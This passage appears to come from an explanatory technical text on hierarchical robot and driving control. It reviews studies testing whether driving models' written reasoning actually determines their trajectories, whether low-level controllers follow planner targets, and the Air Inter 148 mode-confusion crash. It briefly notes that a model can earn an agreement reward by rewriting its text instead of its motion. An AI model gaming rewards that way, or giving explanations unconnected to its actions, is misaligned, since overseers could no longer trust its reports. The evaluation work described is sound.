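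On two tasks, putting bottles in a bin and building a tower, the average score was 0.21 with fixed ten-step commands, 0.415 with planning and variable durations, and 0.545 when the monitor was added. The monitor cut short 41 of 155 long commands in the bottle task. Each task had only five test layouts, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the design suits cases where the planner is slow and most commands go as expected.

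### Recognizing a wrong duration

Some signs of a wrong duration are visible on the robot, and others only in a log that records when each command starts and ends:

| Sign | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The robot finishes a step, then stands idle or starts it again | The interval is too long, or the detector missed the success |
| The error grows during each command and drops just after the next one | The command lasts too long for the speed of the scene |
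| The robot hesitates, and each new command nearly repeats the last | The planner replans before anything has changed |
| The robot pauses between commands | Computing takes too long and doesn't overlap with the motion |
| The robot swings from side to side around its target | The low level responds too slowly for the rate of new commands |
| The planner orders the robot to put down an object it never picked up | The detector reported success too early |

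To confirm the cause, a designer can run the same tasks with commands that run half as long and twice as long, changing nothing else. The success rate alone may not reveal the problem, so *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) suggests also measuring reaction delay, wasted actions and computation used. To measure reaction delay, the designer should introduce a disturbance, such as moving the cup just after the robot starts to reach for it, and time how long the robot keeps reaching for the old position.

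## Checking whether readable commands explain the behaviour

Suppose the car from the earlier example stops halfway through its right turn, and an investigator reads its command log. What the log reveals depends on the level at which the planner issued its commands:

| Logged command | What an observer can check | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Motor voltage | Whether the motor stayed within its limits | The purpose of the motion |
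| Steering and pedal values | Whether the car steered or braked harshly | Where the car was due to be three seconds later |
| Timed waypoints | Whether the plan leaves the road or hits someone | The reason for the plan |
| Meta-action | Whether the manoeuvre suits the traffic | The exact path and braking |
| Sentence with a reason | Whether the reason fits the scene | The exact motion, and whether the reason affected it |

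Waypoints allow the most precise check. The third waypoint in that turn was 5.45 metres forward and 2.15 metres to the right after 1.5 seconds. If a pedestrian will be 5.0 metres forward and 2.5 metres to the right at that moment, they will be 0.57 metres from the car's centre, and a car 1.8 metres wide will hit them. Tampuu and colleagues also consider waypoints easier to interpret than momentary steering commands.

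Stopping for a red light and stopping for a pedestrian can produce the same waypoints. A sentence can state the reason for stopping in words anyone can read, but it doesn't specify how hard the car will brake, so software can't test it for collisions.

### Readable and faithful commands

A command is readable if a person can understand it. It is *faithful* if a different command would have produced a correspondingly different motion. A passenger who correctly announces every turn gives a readable account of the drive but has no influence on the car. The say-do gap, which measures how often the stated decision differs from the planned motion, would still be zero for this passenger.

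In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Gammelli and Pavone (2026) draw a related distinction. They call written reasoning functional if it improves performance, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its decision.

The lower layer can ignore its commands if its other inputs give it enough information to choose a motion. Minitaur's low-level controller had no information about the path, so it could only steer as the planner commanded. A controller that also receives camera images can work out a motion from them and ignore the language command.

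Many driving models have such a bypass. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), from NVIDIA, describes a model that writes a short explanation and then passes its internal state to a second network, which generates the trajectory. That state covers the camera images and the car's recent motion as well as the text, so the explanation a person reads is only part of what the second network receives.

### Learned commands that nobody can read

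Minitaur's commands have the opposite problem, since they affect the robot's direction but are short lists of numbers with no readable meaning. Jain and colleagues let training determine the commands' meaning because designing skills by hand is tedious and requires a separate reward for each skill. They trained both layers with one reward, for progress along the path. When they moved the robot to a second path and retrained only the planner, the planner learned significantly faster than a flat controller or a planner that sent readable steering angles to a separately trained low level.

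To test what the numbers meant, the researchers used two-number commands and ran each for six seconds. Trying every combination of ten values for each number takes 100 runs, or ten minutes of simulated walking. Their best controller used four numbers, which would take 10,000 runs, or almost 17 hours. That is still practical in simulation, but testing 100 numbers this way would be impossible.

Words aren't the only readable alternative. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-OS*, compared three kinds of plan on ten long simulated tasks for a robot arm. One was text. Another consisted of marks on the camera image, such as the gripper's path and boxes around objects. The third was a picture of the scene a short time later. All versions used the same small language model and 50 demonstrations per task. Without any plan, the robot succeeded in 66.0% of attempts. With plans, the success rates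 in percent were:

| How the system used plans | Text | Marks | Picture | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted them in training only | 68.0 | 71.0 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Generated them before acting, in one connected network | 60.5 | 52.5 | 67.5 | 50.7 |
| Passed them from a planner to a separate low-level controller | 63.5 | 69.0 | 71.7 | 74.2 |

Marks and pictures were also easier to carry out than text. When the researchers supplied correct plans, the separate low-level controller completed 84% of subtasks from text, 93% from marks and 90% from pictures. The text plans were long, with eight fields ranging from the task to the gripper's position, so shorter text might have done better. Still, a drawn path specifies more of the motion than a sentence does, and is at least as easy for a person to check.

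Learning to predict plans during training improved the success rate of the robots that generated no plans while working. Therefore, showing that a system performs better with written reasoning doesn't show that it acts on what it writes.

Gao and colleagues did not test learned numerical commands, so their study can't tell a designer how much performance readable commands cost.

### Editing a driving model's own reasoning

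Researchers can test whether a car acts on its written reasoning by changing only the text. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues did this with four models in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (October 2026). The models were AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and its successor Alpamayo-1.5. The scenes came from real recordings, 799 from DriveLM and 349 from PhysicalAI-AV.

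Each model first wrote its reasoning for a scene. The researchers then edited the text, fed it back and had the model plan a trajectory from it, with the same images, motion history and random seed. They made five kinds of edit:

- *Rewrite*: a language model changes the decision. For example, a nudge to the left around a truck on the right becomes a nudge to the right around a truck on the left.
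- *Negate*: a template contradicts the decision. Stopping for a pedestrian becomes driving on because the road is clear.
- *Swap*: a decision from another scene replaces the original.
- *Filler*: meaningless characters of the same length replace the text.
- *Delete*: the text disappears.

A model might react to any change of wording, even one that leaves the meaning intact. The researchers therefore also paraphrased each text and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

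$$\Delta_T = D(a_T,\,a_{\text{self}}) - D(a_{\text{paraphrase}},\,a_{\text{self}})$$

Here $a_{\text{self}}$ is the trajectory from the model's own text, $a_T$ is the trajectory after edit $T$, and $D$ is the average distance between matching points on two trajectories. If a rewrite that changes the meaning moves the trajectory by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3 metres, the effect of the changed meaning is 0.6 metres.

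Finally, they blanked the cameras and measured how far that moved each model's trajectory, which was between 2.37 and 3.28 metres on average. This gives a yardstick for each model. As percentages of the effect of blanking the cameras, the effects of the edits were:

| Model and recordings | Rewrite | Negate | Swap | Filler | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 8.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 16.6 | 19.0 |
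| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 10.1 | 1.4 | 4.3 | 17.1 | 25.9 |
| ORION, DriveLM | −0.7 | 4.4 | 0.9 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 14.9 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 19.5 | 18.3 | 14.5 | 3.0 | 0.2 |

Changing the stated decision never had more than 19.5% of the effect of blanking the cameras when measured along the whole trajectory, or 22.6% when measured at its end. AutoVLA's and ORION's trajectories changed more when the text was missing or meaningless than when it stated a different decision. For ORION, changing the decision had slightly less effect than paraphrasing the text. This may be partly because its trajectory planner receives a numerical summary of the language model's state instead of the text itself.

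Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Yet deleting its reasoning had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it, so the model apparently planned much the same route without any text. Wrong text could change the route, but in ordinary driving the text may add little to what the images already determine.

### Removing the object that the text mentions

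Editing the text can't show whether the reasoning is about the actual scene. Manalu and colleagues therefore also erased objects that the models had cited as reasons, such as a stopped truck, and had three of the models write new reasoning and plan again. Software located each object in every image, people corrected the outlines, and an image editor filled in the background. Five people rated three candidate editors, and the researchers used the one with the highest average, 4.61 out of 5, which scored well partly because it also removed shadows and reflections. This produced 157 cases for Alpamayo-1.5, 164 for Alpamayo-R1 and 104 for AutoVLA.

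The new reasoning text never implied that a removed object was still present, so to that extent it depends on the scene. But the trajectory didn't always follow the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first generated text describing a nudge to the right because of a stopped truck. With the truck removed, the text described a nudge to the left because of a different vehicle, but the planned path hardly changed. The researchers inspected all the cases by eye and don't report how often the path failed to follow the text.

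They also checked unedited outputs by comparing the stated direction with the side on which the planned trajectory ended:

| Model and recordings | Ended on the stated side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 93% |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 46% |

The ranking is almost the reverse of the one from the text edits. AutoVLA usually drives in the direction it states, but changing its text has little effect on its trajectory. The two may agree because both depend on the same images and driving instruction, such as "turn left". Alpamayo-1.5 responds more to changes in its text, but its stated direction predicted the final side no better than chance.

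### How much these tests can prove

A car that nudges aside and returns to its lane would also be expected to produce a chance-level result. *Alpamayo-R1* defines a nudge within the lane as temporary, and a nudge across the lane line as ending back in the original lane. After a completed nudge, the car is near the centre of the lane, so a few centimetres determine whether it counts as left or right. On a bend, the side may depend more on the road than on the nudge.

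Returning nudges probably lower the Alpamayo scores, but they would have to occur in almost every scene to explain the scores completely. Suppose Alpamayo-1.5 always had a 90% chance of moving in the stated direction, but returning nudges made the final side random in half of the scenes. Measured agreement would then be about 70%, far above the actual 46%. Even if four in five scenes were returning nudges, it would be 58%. Turns and full lane changes should end on the stated side, so counting agreement separately for each type of manoeuvre would help show how much returning nudges lower the scores. It would also make the comparison with AutoVLA fairer. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's "left" and "right" trajectories typically ended 7 metres apart, so many of them were probably turns.

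The 19.5% figure has a different weakness, because how far a trajectory should move depends on the decision. If a car replaces a half-metre nudge to the left with one to the right, the two paths are a metre apart during the nudge. If the nudge lasts half the planned time, the average distance between the paths is 0.5 metres, or 15% of the effect of blanking Alpamayo-1.5's cameras, so a car that obeyed the edit perfectly would score less than 19.5%.

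By contrast, if a car at 10 metres per second keeps its speed instead of braking gently to a stop, the two trajectories are about 16 metres apart on average over 6.4 seconds. The average effect of 0.64 metres behind the 19.5% figure could therefore come from a car that followed one such edit in 25 and ignored the rest. An average over both kinds of decision can't show how often the car did what the new text stated, so researchers would have to count the scenes in which it did.

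A model may also be right to ignore the edited text. If the cameras show a pedestrian and the edited text describes the road as clear, the car should stop. Many edits contradict the images in this way, so a weak response may reflect good driving. A fairer test would use scenes in which more than one action is safe, such as an obstacle that the car can pass on either side.

This defence helps with safety more than with interpretability. If a car brakes correctly regardless of its text, passengers are safer, but the text doesn't explain the braking. In a more extreme case, *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory reasons to brake hard, turn or accelerate strongly in the same scene. The trajectories were nearly identical whenever the model had either camera images or its motion history. The size of a nudge can't explain this result, because these decisions should produce very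 different motions.

The evidence is strong that the text often has little effect on the motion, but the claim that Alpamayo's stated direction carries no information about its path is less well supported.

### What developers can do about it

According to NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1*, earlier training texts often gave vague advice, such as to be cautious, or reasons the driver couldn't have known yet. NVIDIA's labels instead name at most one decision about speed and one about direction, and give only causes visible in the preceding two seconds. NVIDIA trained its model on 700,000 video segments labelled this way.

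Written reasoning improved the driving in NVIDIA's tests. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of six predicted trajectories was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.928 for a model that wrote only meta-actions and 0.994 for one that wrote nothing. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs with reasoning and 17% without. The robot experiments in VLA-OS show that such a gain can come from the training itself, even if the text doesn't affect how the car drives.

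The developers also rewarded agreement directly, as DriveMA's did. Their software converts the planned trajectory into a sequence of small motions, such as "steer left" or "gentle decelerate", and compares it with the behaviour described in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. Because the software examines the whole sequence, it can recognize a nudge that returns to the lane. For a model with half a billion parameters, the results were:

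| Training | Reasoning quality (0–5) | Agreement | Trajectory error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Plus reward for reasoning quality | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Plus reward for agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Plus reward for safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding reasoning quality alone improved the explanations but made them less accurate descriptions of the car's own plan. The quality score came from another AI model, which compared each text with a reference explanation and didn't consider the trajectory. A designer who judges a system by how sensible its explanations sound could therefore make it less interpretable.

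The reward for agreement more than reversed the loss. But training had optimized this same measure, so a separate test would be more convincing. As with DriveMA, a model can also earn the reward by changing its text instead of its motion. Gammelli and Pavone argue that training for agreement is necessary but not sufficient, because the reasoning steps may still be inconsistent or unrelated to the scene. Their training method improved faithfulness by 4% over the leading agreement-based method on driving benchmarks, which suggests that the problem is hard to fix through training.

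The October study offers some indirect support for NVIDIA's approach. The Alpamayo-R1 version it tested had learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 had also received reinforcement learning, and only Alpamayo-1.5 responded clearly to all three changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues treat this as a comparison of training methods. However, NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026) reports that Alpamayo-1.5 also has a newer vision-language model, so training may not explain the whole difference.

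Developers use these texts as evidence of safety, so the question matters outside research too. NVIDIA's guide to the newer Alpamayo 2 Super, which the October study didn't test, describes the reasoning as insight into why the model made a decision and uses it in safety validation. The guide also suggests checking whether the trajectory agrees with the stated meta-action. This is a sensible start, but it doesn't test whether the trajectory depends on the meta-action.

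### A short audit

Anyone who hears that a system is interpretable because its commands are in words can check the claim in five steps:

1. Ask what the lower layer receives. If the words never reach it, they are a commentary. If it also receives images or the planner's internal state, the words may have little effect, and the remaining steps are essential.
2. Compare words and motion in ordinary runs, using the whole motion instead of the endpoint. Report turns, lane changes, nudges and stops separately, and compare the result with chance. If a car goes straight 90% of the time, text that always states "go straight" will agree 90% of the time.
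3. In simulation, change the command in scenes where either choice is safe, and paraphrase it as a control. Count how often the motion changes to match the new command.
4. Remove the object given as the reason, and in a separate run remove a similar object that the text doesn't mention. If the explanation is right, removing the first should usually change the motion more.
5. Repeat the tests after every retraining. If the system fails step 3, investigators should reconstruct incidents from the waypoints and sensor data, and treat the text as a hypothesis about the cause.

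## Testing whether the low level follows its commands

Designers can test whether the low-level controller follows its commands by changing a command and checking whether the motion changes. This works for commands given as numbers as well as words. The test is needed even if nobody will read the commands, because a robot can succeed at its tasks while its low-level controller ignores the planner. Some other problems with commands don't show up in a test that checks only whether the controller follows them.

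### Six ways a command goes wrong

| What goes wrong | Example | Likelier with |
|---|---|---|
| The low-level controller ignores the command | The command is "put the cup on the left plate", but the robot uses the right plate, as in nearly all of its recordings | Coarse commands |
| It ties the command to the wrong object | The command is "grasp the screw", but the robot picks up the corn | Coarse commands |
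| It meets the command in a way nobody wanted | The command is "clear the table", and the robot sweeps the cups onto the floor | Coarse commands |
| It cannot carry out the command | The target is 90 centimetres away, but the arm reaches only 80 | Fine commands |
| The command arrives too late | The gripper closes where a moving cup was a second ago | Fine commands |
| The two layers give a symbol different meanings | The planner sends 30 degrees as "30", and the controller applies it as 30 radians | Fine commands |

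The command "Clear the table" doesn't specify where to put the cups or how fast to move them, so the low-level controller can follow it and still break them. A list of joint angles leaves the controller much less room to do this.

Fine commands commit the planner to exact values, which can be wrong for the robot or the current situation. Gao and colleagues point out in their survey that one arm may be unable to make a motion that another can, and that a well-placed target can go out of date before the robot acts on it. If a conveyor carries a cup at 10 centimetres per second, a waypoint based on a one-second-old image is 10 centimetres off. The command "Pick up the cup" would still be correct, provided the low-level controller has its own camera.

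Fine commands are also usually numbers without units. A value of 0.1 could be in radians or degrees, and it could be an absolute target or a delta. Words cause fewer mix-ups of this kind, but "left" could still mean the robot's left or the left of a person facing it.

These are only tendencies. A coarse command like "open the door" is impossible to carry out if the door is locked. Whether a controller ignores its commands probably depends more on its other inputs than on how detailed the commands are. The best-measured case of ignored commands involves waypoints, which are fairly detailed.

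### A descent angle that became a descent rate

On 20 January 1992, Air Inter flight 148, an Airbus A320 from Lyon, flew into a mountain on its approach to Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. The pilots were in effect the planner, and the autopilot was the low-level controller. The French Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes how the same digits could mean two different things in the pilots' commands to the autopilot.

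The pilots set the descent by turning a knob next to a small display window. In one mode, the number was an angle, and each click changed it by 0.1 degrees. In the other, it was a vertical speed, and each click changed it by 100 feet per minute. The window showed only two digits, so a descent angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "−3.3" and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "−33". A separate button, some distance from the knob, switched between the modes. Letters about a third the size of the digits showed which mode was active.

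While briefing the approach, the captain had worked out a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. The matching vertical speed follows from the aircraft's speed over the ground. At 145 knots, a plausible approach speed, an aircraft covers 145 × 6,076/60, or about 14,700 feet per minute, so

$$\text{vertical speed} = 14{,}700 \times \tan 3.3^\circ \approx 850 \text{ feet per minute}$$

The Commission gives the correct descent rate as about 800 feet per minute, but the autopilot descended at 3,300, about four times as fast. The aircraft began its descent at the right distance from the airport, at 5,000 feet, and hit the mountain about a minute later at 2,620 feet. Even at 850 feet per minute, it would still have been above 4,000 feet by then, higher than the mountain's 2,710-foot summit.

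The investigators could not establish the cause with certainty. They rated two explanations "quite probable":

- The pilots believed that the autopilot was in angle mode. They had either forgotten to switch modes or pressed an identical button nearby, which changes the altitude display between feet and metres.
- The captain knew that the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode, but dialled the number from the briefing out of habit.

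In both cases, the number was originally an angle, but the autopilot applied it as a rate. The Commission considered a technical fault, such as a broken mode button or a value corrupted on its way to the autopilot, much less likely but could not rule it out. Eight months later, a control unit on another Air Inter A320 did corrupt values.

The investigators had to infer even the active mode, because the flight recorder didn't store it. They simulated the last turn and the start of the descent in both modes, compared the results with the recorded flight, and concluded that the autopilot was almost certainly in vertical-speed mode.

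If the mix-up happened as they suspected, the autopilot did exactly what its command specified. An engineer who compared the commanded descent rate with the actual one would have found almost no tracking error. The guidance bars on the pilots' main display were centred because the aircraft was following its command, but pilots normally take centred bars as a sign that all is well. That display showed the selected heading, altitude and speed, but not the selected descent angle or rate.

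The pilots could have noticed the mix-up in time to avoid the crash. The vertical-speed reading turned amber about 40 seconds before impact, and the nose was unusually low. But both pilots were new to the A320, with 162 and 61 hours on it, and were busy lining up with the runway. The Commission also lists poor cross-checking between them and the lack of a ground-proximity warning system among the reasons they didn't notice.

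In *Recommendations relating to the ergonomics of the aircraft-crew interface* (1993), the Commission of Investigation asked for unambiguous units in the window and for the selected value to appear on the main display. *Airbus A320-111*, a case study by the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the resulting changes. The window now shows two more zeros in vertical-speed mode, so the same command appears as "−3300", and the main display shows the selected angle or rate.

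### Measuring whether a robot uses its targets

Ignored commands are harder to notice than a wrong descent rate, because the robot may still do its job. In *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case in a system they had adapted from the VLA π0.5 for the experiment. The planner, a VLM, wrote up to seven waypoints at a time, each with a target position, a gripper state and a duration of at most 32 steps. The low-level controller, a smaller network, turned each waypoint into actions. It also received the robot's current state and the planner's internal representation of the camera images and the task instruction.

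The low-level controller was a flow-matching network, so the same inputs with new random noise gave a slightly different motion. Xie and colleagues used this natural variation as a yardstick for *sensitivity*:

$$S = \frac{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta;\,\epsilon)-\pi(q;\,\epsilon)\rVert}{\operatorname{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\,\epsilon')-\pi(q;\,\epsilon)\rVert}$$

Here $\pi$ gives the controller's actions, $q$ is the target, $\delta$ is the change to the target, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ are two samples of noise. All other inputs stay the same. The double bars stand for the typical size of the difference over all the actions carried out. If S is 100%, changing the target alters the actions as much as drawing new noise does.

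Sensitivity doesn't show whether the target helps the robot, so the researchers also defined *utility*:

$$U = \text{success rate with the full plan} - \text{success rate with the targets erased}$$

Erasing a target meant replacing it with the robot's position at the start of that stretch of motion. The gripper states and durations stayed in the plan.

They measured S on 64 stretches of motion and U on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with 50 starting states each. In the baseline, erasing the target gave an S of 0.6%. If new noise typically moved the hand by 1 centimetre, erasing the target would move it by about 0.06 millimetres. Success stayed at 91.0%, so U was zero.

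Changing the target position, the main thing the planner had to work out, made almost no difference to the controller's actions. The controller did respond to its other inputs. Swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise variation, swapping the instruction by 158%, and adding four steps to a waypoint's duration by 19%.

### Why training allows this

The low-level controller learned by imitation, and it could usually predict the recorded actions without the target. Suppose that in every recording that starts with a pepper on the left plate, the arm reaches for that pepper. A network that relies on the image then predicts the motion as well as one that relies on the waypoint, so training doesn't favor the second. To learn to follow the waypoint, the network would need recordings in which the same scene leads to different targets.

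The duration had more influence, perhaps because it is harder to infer from an image. A photograph of a robot doesn't show how many steps the planner has allotted to the next movement.

High task success is therefore weak evidence that the layers work together. The baseline scored 91.0%, and a designer could easily have credited much of that to the planner's waypoints. The waypoints would also have looked sensible in a log, because the planner had learned them from the same recordings.

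### Why supplying the target more directly failed

To make the low-level network respond more to its target, Xie and colleagues calculated the displacement from the robot's current position to the target and fed it into every layer. Sensitivity to the target rose to 348%, but success fell sharply to 15%, and every failed attempt ran out of time.

The displacement made the actions too easy to predict. In the recordings, the distance to the target roughly equals the sum of the actions the network must predict. If the hand must move 12 centimetres in 12 steps, the network can predict about 1 centimetre per step without using the image. This works well in training, where every target comes from the recording. At run time, the targets come from the planner and contain errors, and a controller that barely uses its cameras can't correct them.

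The researchers then built a repaired version, called *normalized goal modulation*. It still feeds the displacement into every layer, but with three restrictions:

- The extra input affects only the early part of the process that turns noise into actions, when the rough direction takes shape. It fades out before the final refinements, which have to rely more on the images.
- During training, the researchers added random errors to the targets but kept the recorded actions the same. The errors were large, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the typical spread of the displacements. The network could therefore treat a target only as a rough guide.
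- In 15% of training examples, a placeholder replaced the target, so the network also had to learn to act without one.

The errors and placeholders applied to both the original target input and the new one, because otherwise the network could have kept reading the exact target from the original.

The three versions compare as follows on LIBERO-Long. The image column shows how strongly each version responded to a different camera image, relative to the baseline.

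| Version | S for an erased target | Response to images | Success with full plan | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6% | 100% | 91.0% | 0.0 points |
| Direct injection | 348% | 27% | 15% | 14 points |
| Repaired | 42.6% | 82% | 96.2% | 7.4 points |

The version that failed has the highest sensitivity *and* the highest utility. A designer who looked only at S and U would have picked the worst of the three, so both figures need to be read alongside the success rate and the response to the scene. (The version with direct injection also used a slower planner than the other two. This can't explain its collapse, since the same planner reached 92.2% with the ordinary input.)

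The repair also helped on the other three LIBERO test sets, and average success over all four rose from 95.85% to 98.45%. It's unclear how much of this gain came from using the targets. The errors and placeholders may also have made the network more robust in general, and the restrictions weren't tested separately.

### What the 7.4 points mean

With its targets erased, the repaired version still succeeded in 96.2 − 7.4 = 88.8% of attempts. Each erased target was the robot's own position, so a controller that strictly followed its targets would have stood still and failed nearly every task.

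The repair therefore made the targets useful but not binding. This may be a good compromise for a robot that tidies a kitchen, since the low-level controller can make up for a bad waypoint. But if a planner tried to stop the robot by sending its current position as the target, the robot would probably carry on with the task.

The result also doesn't show whether the robot would go somewhere else if the planner sent a different target. S measures how much the actions change but not in which direction, and the target tests only erased targets without replacing them. A controller could score well on both measures and still fail to reach for the banana when all its recordings start with the pepper. Testing this requires supplying a different target and measuring where the hand goes.

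### Plans that arrived too late

The original planner was also slow. It wrote each waypoint one number at a time, and a full plan in simulation required 57 passes through the large model. On a real robot with two arms, writing a plan took 1,094 milliseconds, and running the low-level controller brought the total to 1,266 milliseconds. Each request produced only about half a second of motion, so the arms stood still 71% of the time.

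Xie and colleagues changed the planner to produce a whole waypoint in each pass. This cut the passes to eight and the planning time to 125 milliseconds, for a total of 293 milliseconds per request. The arms moved 66% of the time, up from 29%. Average success in simulation fell from 96.70% to 95.85%, but the repair to the low-level controller then more than made up for the drop.

The robot had three tasks: putting a pepper and a banana into boxes, swapping two peppers between plates, and placing objects on a shelf by colour. Out of 60 attempts with each version, it succeeded 48 times with the slow planner, 46 times with the fast one, and 51 times with the fast planner and the repaired controller. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

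The objects stayed still while the robot waited, which is probably why faster planning didn't raise the success rate. On a conveyor moving at 10 centimetres per second, a cup would travel about 3 centimetres during the fast system's delay, when a gripper might still catch it, but almost 13 during the slow system's, when a catch would be unlikely. Tests for late commands should therefore use moving objects, and log when each camera image is taken and when the resulting motion starts.

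### A test procedure

Before testing, the designer should write down the physical motion each command should produce, such as "the hand moves 10 centimetres to the robot's left" or "the aircraft loses 850 feet per minute". The designer should base this on what the planner intends by the command, and check the result with an independent measurement. If the expected motion is copied from the low-level controller's documentation, a mix-up like the one on flight 148 will pass the test.

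**This test changes only the command.** The tester saves the low-level controller's inputs at several dozen moments from ordinary runs. For each moment, the tester keeps the images, the robot's state and the random noise the same, replaces the command with another that is safe and possible in that scene, and compares the outputs. The comparison takes no robot time. If the controller doesn't use random noise, S has no denominator, and the tester can instead compare the change in output with the change caused by a new camera image.

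The direction of the change is worth recording as well as its size. If the new target is 10 centimetres further left and the hand ends up 4 centimetres further left, the controller has followed 40% of the change. If the hand ends up 4 centimetres further right, S is the same, but the controller hasn't followed the change. For commands in words, the tester can count how often the robot does what the new words say, as with the edits to driving models' written reasoning.

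**Changing only the scene** tests whether the controller responds as its command requires. A PD controller that receives a joint angle shouldn't react when a cup is moved, but a controller that receives "pick up the cup" should follow the cup. Swapping two objects shows whether the controller has tied the command to the right one. If the command is "grasp the screw" and the gripper still goes to the same place after the swap, the controller is repeating a habitual movement instead of tracking the screw. This test also exposes controllers that follow their targets regardless of the scene, like the version with direct injection.

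The designer can **erase the command** by putting a replacement in its place, then compare success rates on complete tasks with and without the original. The replacement should be as neutral as possible, and the designer should work out in advance what a perfectly obedient controller would do with it. An empty sentence contains no instruction, but sending a robot its current position as a target tells it to stay there. If success doesn't fall, either the controller ignores the command or the tasks don't need it. The designer can tell these apart by adding tasks in which the same scene allows two goals and only the command determines which one is right.

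The tester should log collisions, contact forces and anything that moved unnecessarily, as well as success rates, because a robot can meet a command in an unwanted way and still be counted as successful. To check how the system handles impossible commands, the tester can send targets just inside and just outside the arm's reach in simulation. If a target is out of reach, the controller should report a failure to the planner instead of stopping at the nearest point and reporting success.

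### How many trials are enough

The 7.4-point drop comes from 500 attempts with the full plan and 500 with the targets erased. If all the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.962 \times 0.038 + 0.888 \times 0.112}{500}} \approx 0.0165$$

or 1.65 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of 3.2 points, so the true drop is probably between 4.2 and 10.6 points. It's very unlikely to be zero.

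The margin shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. For the same success rates, it would be:

| Trials per condition | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±16 |
| 60 | ±9 |
| 200 | ±5 |
| 500 | ±3 |

A team running 60 trials per condition on a real robot could therefore easily miss a drop of this size. It would need about 195 trials per condition for an 80% chance of detecting it. The baseline's U of 0.0 also has a margin of error. The real drop could be up to about 3.5 points, although the baseline's very low sensitivity makes a large drop implausible.

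Xie and colleagues used the same starting states in both conditions, which usually reduces the standard error of the difference. The full plan succeeded in 481 attempts and the erased plan in 444. If the erased plan never succeeded where the full plan failed, the standard error falls to 1.2 points. If it succeeded in all 19 of the full plan's failures, the standard error is 1.7 points. A tester who records the result for each starting state can calculate the exact figure.

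More trials of the same trained copy don't reduce uncertainty about how U varies between training runs. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, and a second run with different random numbers might give a different U. A designer who wants to know whether a method works should train several copies and test each one, but testing the copy a robot will run is enough to approve that robot.

Trials are also a poor way to find rare mistakes. Even after 500 attempts without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.6%. The Commission of Investigation estimated from reported incidents that A320 crews confused the two descent modes, and took some time to notice, about once in 100,000 flying hours. No practical number of test flights would have revealed that. An engineer could have found the problem by listing every number that passes between the layers, with its units, its reference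 point and the modes that change its meaning, then looking for two commands that appear almost the same.

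## Making the low level carry out the intended command

Besides testing whether a low-level controller follows its commands, engineers can often prove a limit on its tracking error when the commands are positions or speeds, or train it to follow them when they are words. In both cases, the planner also needs information about which commands the controller can carry out.

### Proving a limit on the tracking error

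A planner can safely use a simple model of a car if there is a known limit on how far the real car can stray from the plan. A car 1.9 metres wide in the middle of a lane 3.5 metres wide has 0.8 metres free on each side. If the car never strays more than 0.3 metres from the planned line, the planner can place that line up to 0.5 metres from the middle of the lane.

The 0.3 metres depend on both layers. Suppose the planner moves the line sideways at speed $v$, and the controller moves the car towards the line at $k$ times the tracking error $e$. Then

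$$\frac{de}{dt} = v - k\,e, \qquad |e(t)| \le |e(0)|\,e^{-kt} + \frac{v_{\max}}{k}$$

The first term of the limit is the starting error, which decays over time, while the second remains as long as the line keeps moving. With $k$ = 2 per second and a sideways speed of at most 0.6 metres per second, the second term is at most 0.3 metres. If the planner moved the line at 1 metre per second, the error could reach 0.5 metres, and the planner would have only 0.3 metres of room left.

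Pappas and Girard (2009), in *Hierarchical control system design using approximate simulation*, turned this kind of reasoning into a general method for linear systems. The designer chooses a simple model for the planner and an *interface*, a formula that translates the simple model's inputs into inputs for the real machine. The proof then requires a *simulation function* $W$, which depends on the states of both models and satisfies

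$$W \ge \alpha\bigl(\lVert y_{\text{simple}} - y_{\text{real}}\rVert\bigr), \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} \le -\eta(W) + \gamma(\lVert v\rVert)$$

Here $y$ is the output that matters, such as position, and $\alpha$, $\eta$ and $\gamma$ are increasing functions that start at zero. The first condition means that a small $W$ guarantees a small error. The second means that $W$ shrinks unless the planner's input $v$ is large. In the car example, $W$ is $|e|$, $\eta(W)$ is $2W$, and $\gamma$ is the sideways speed.

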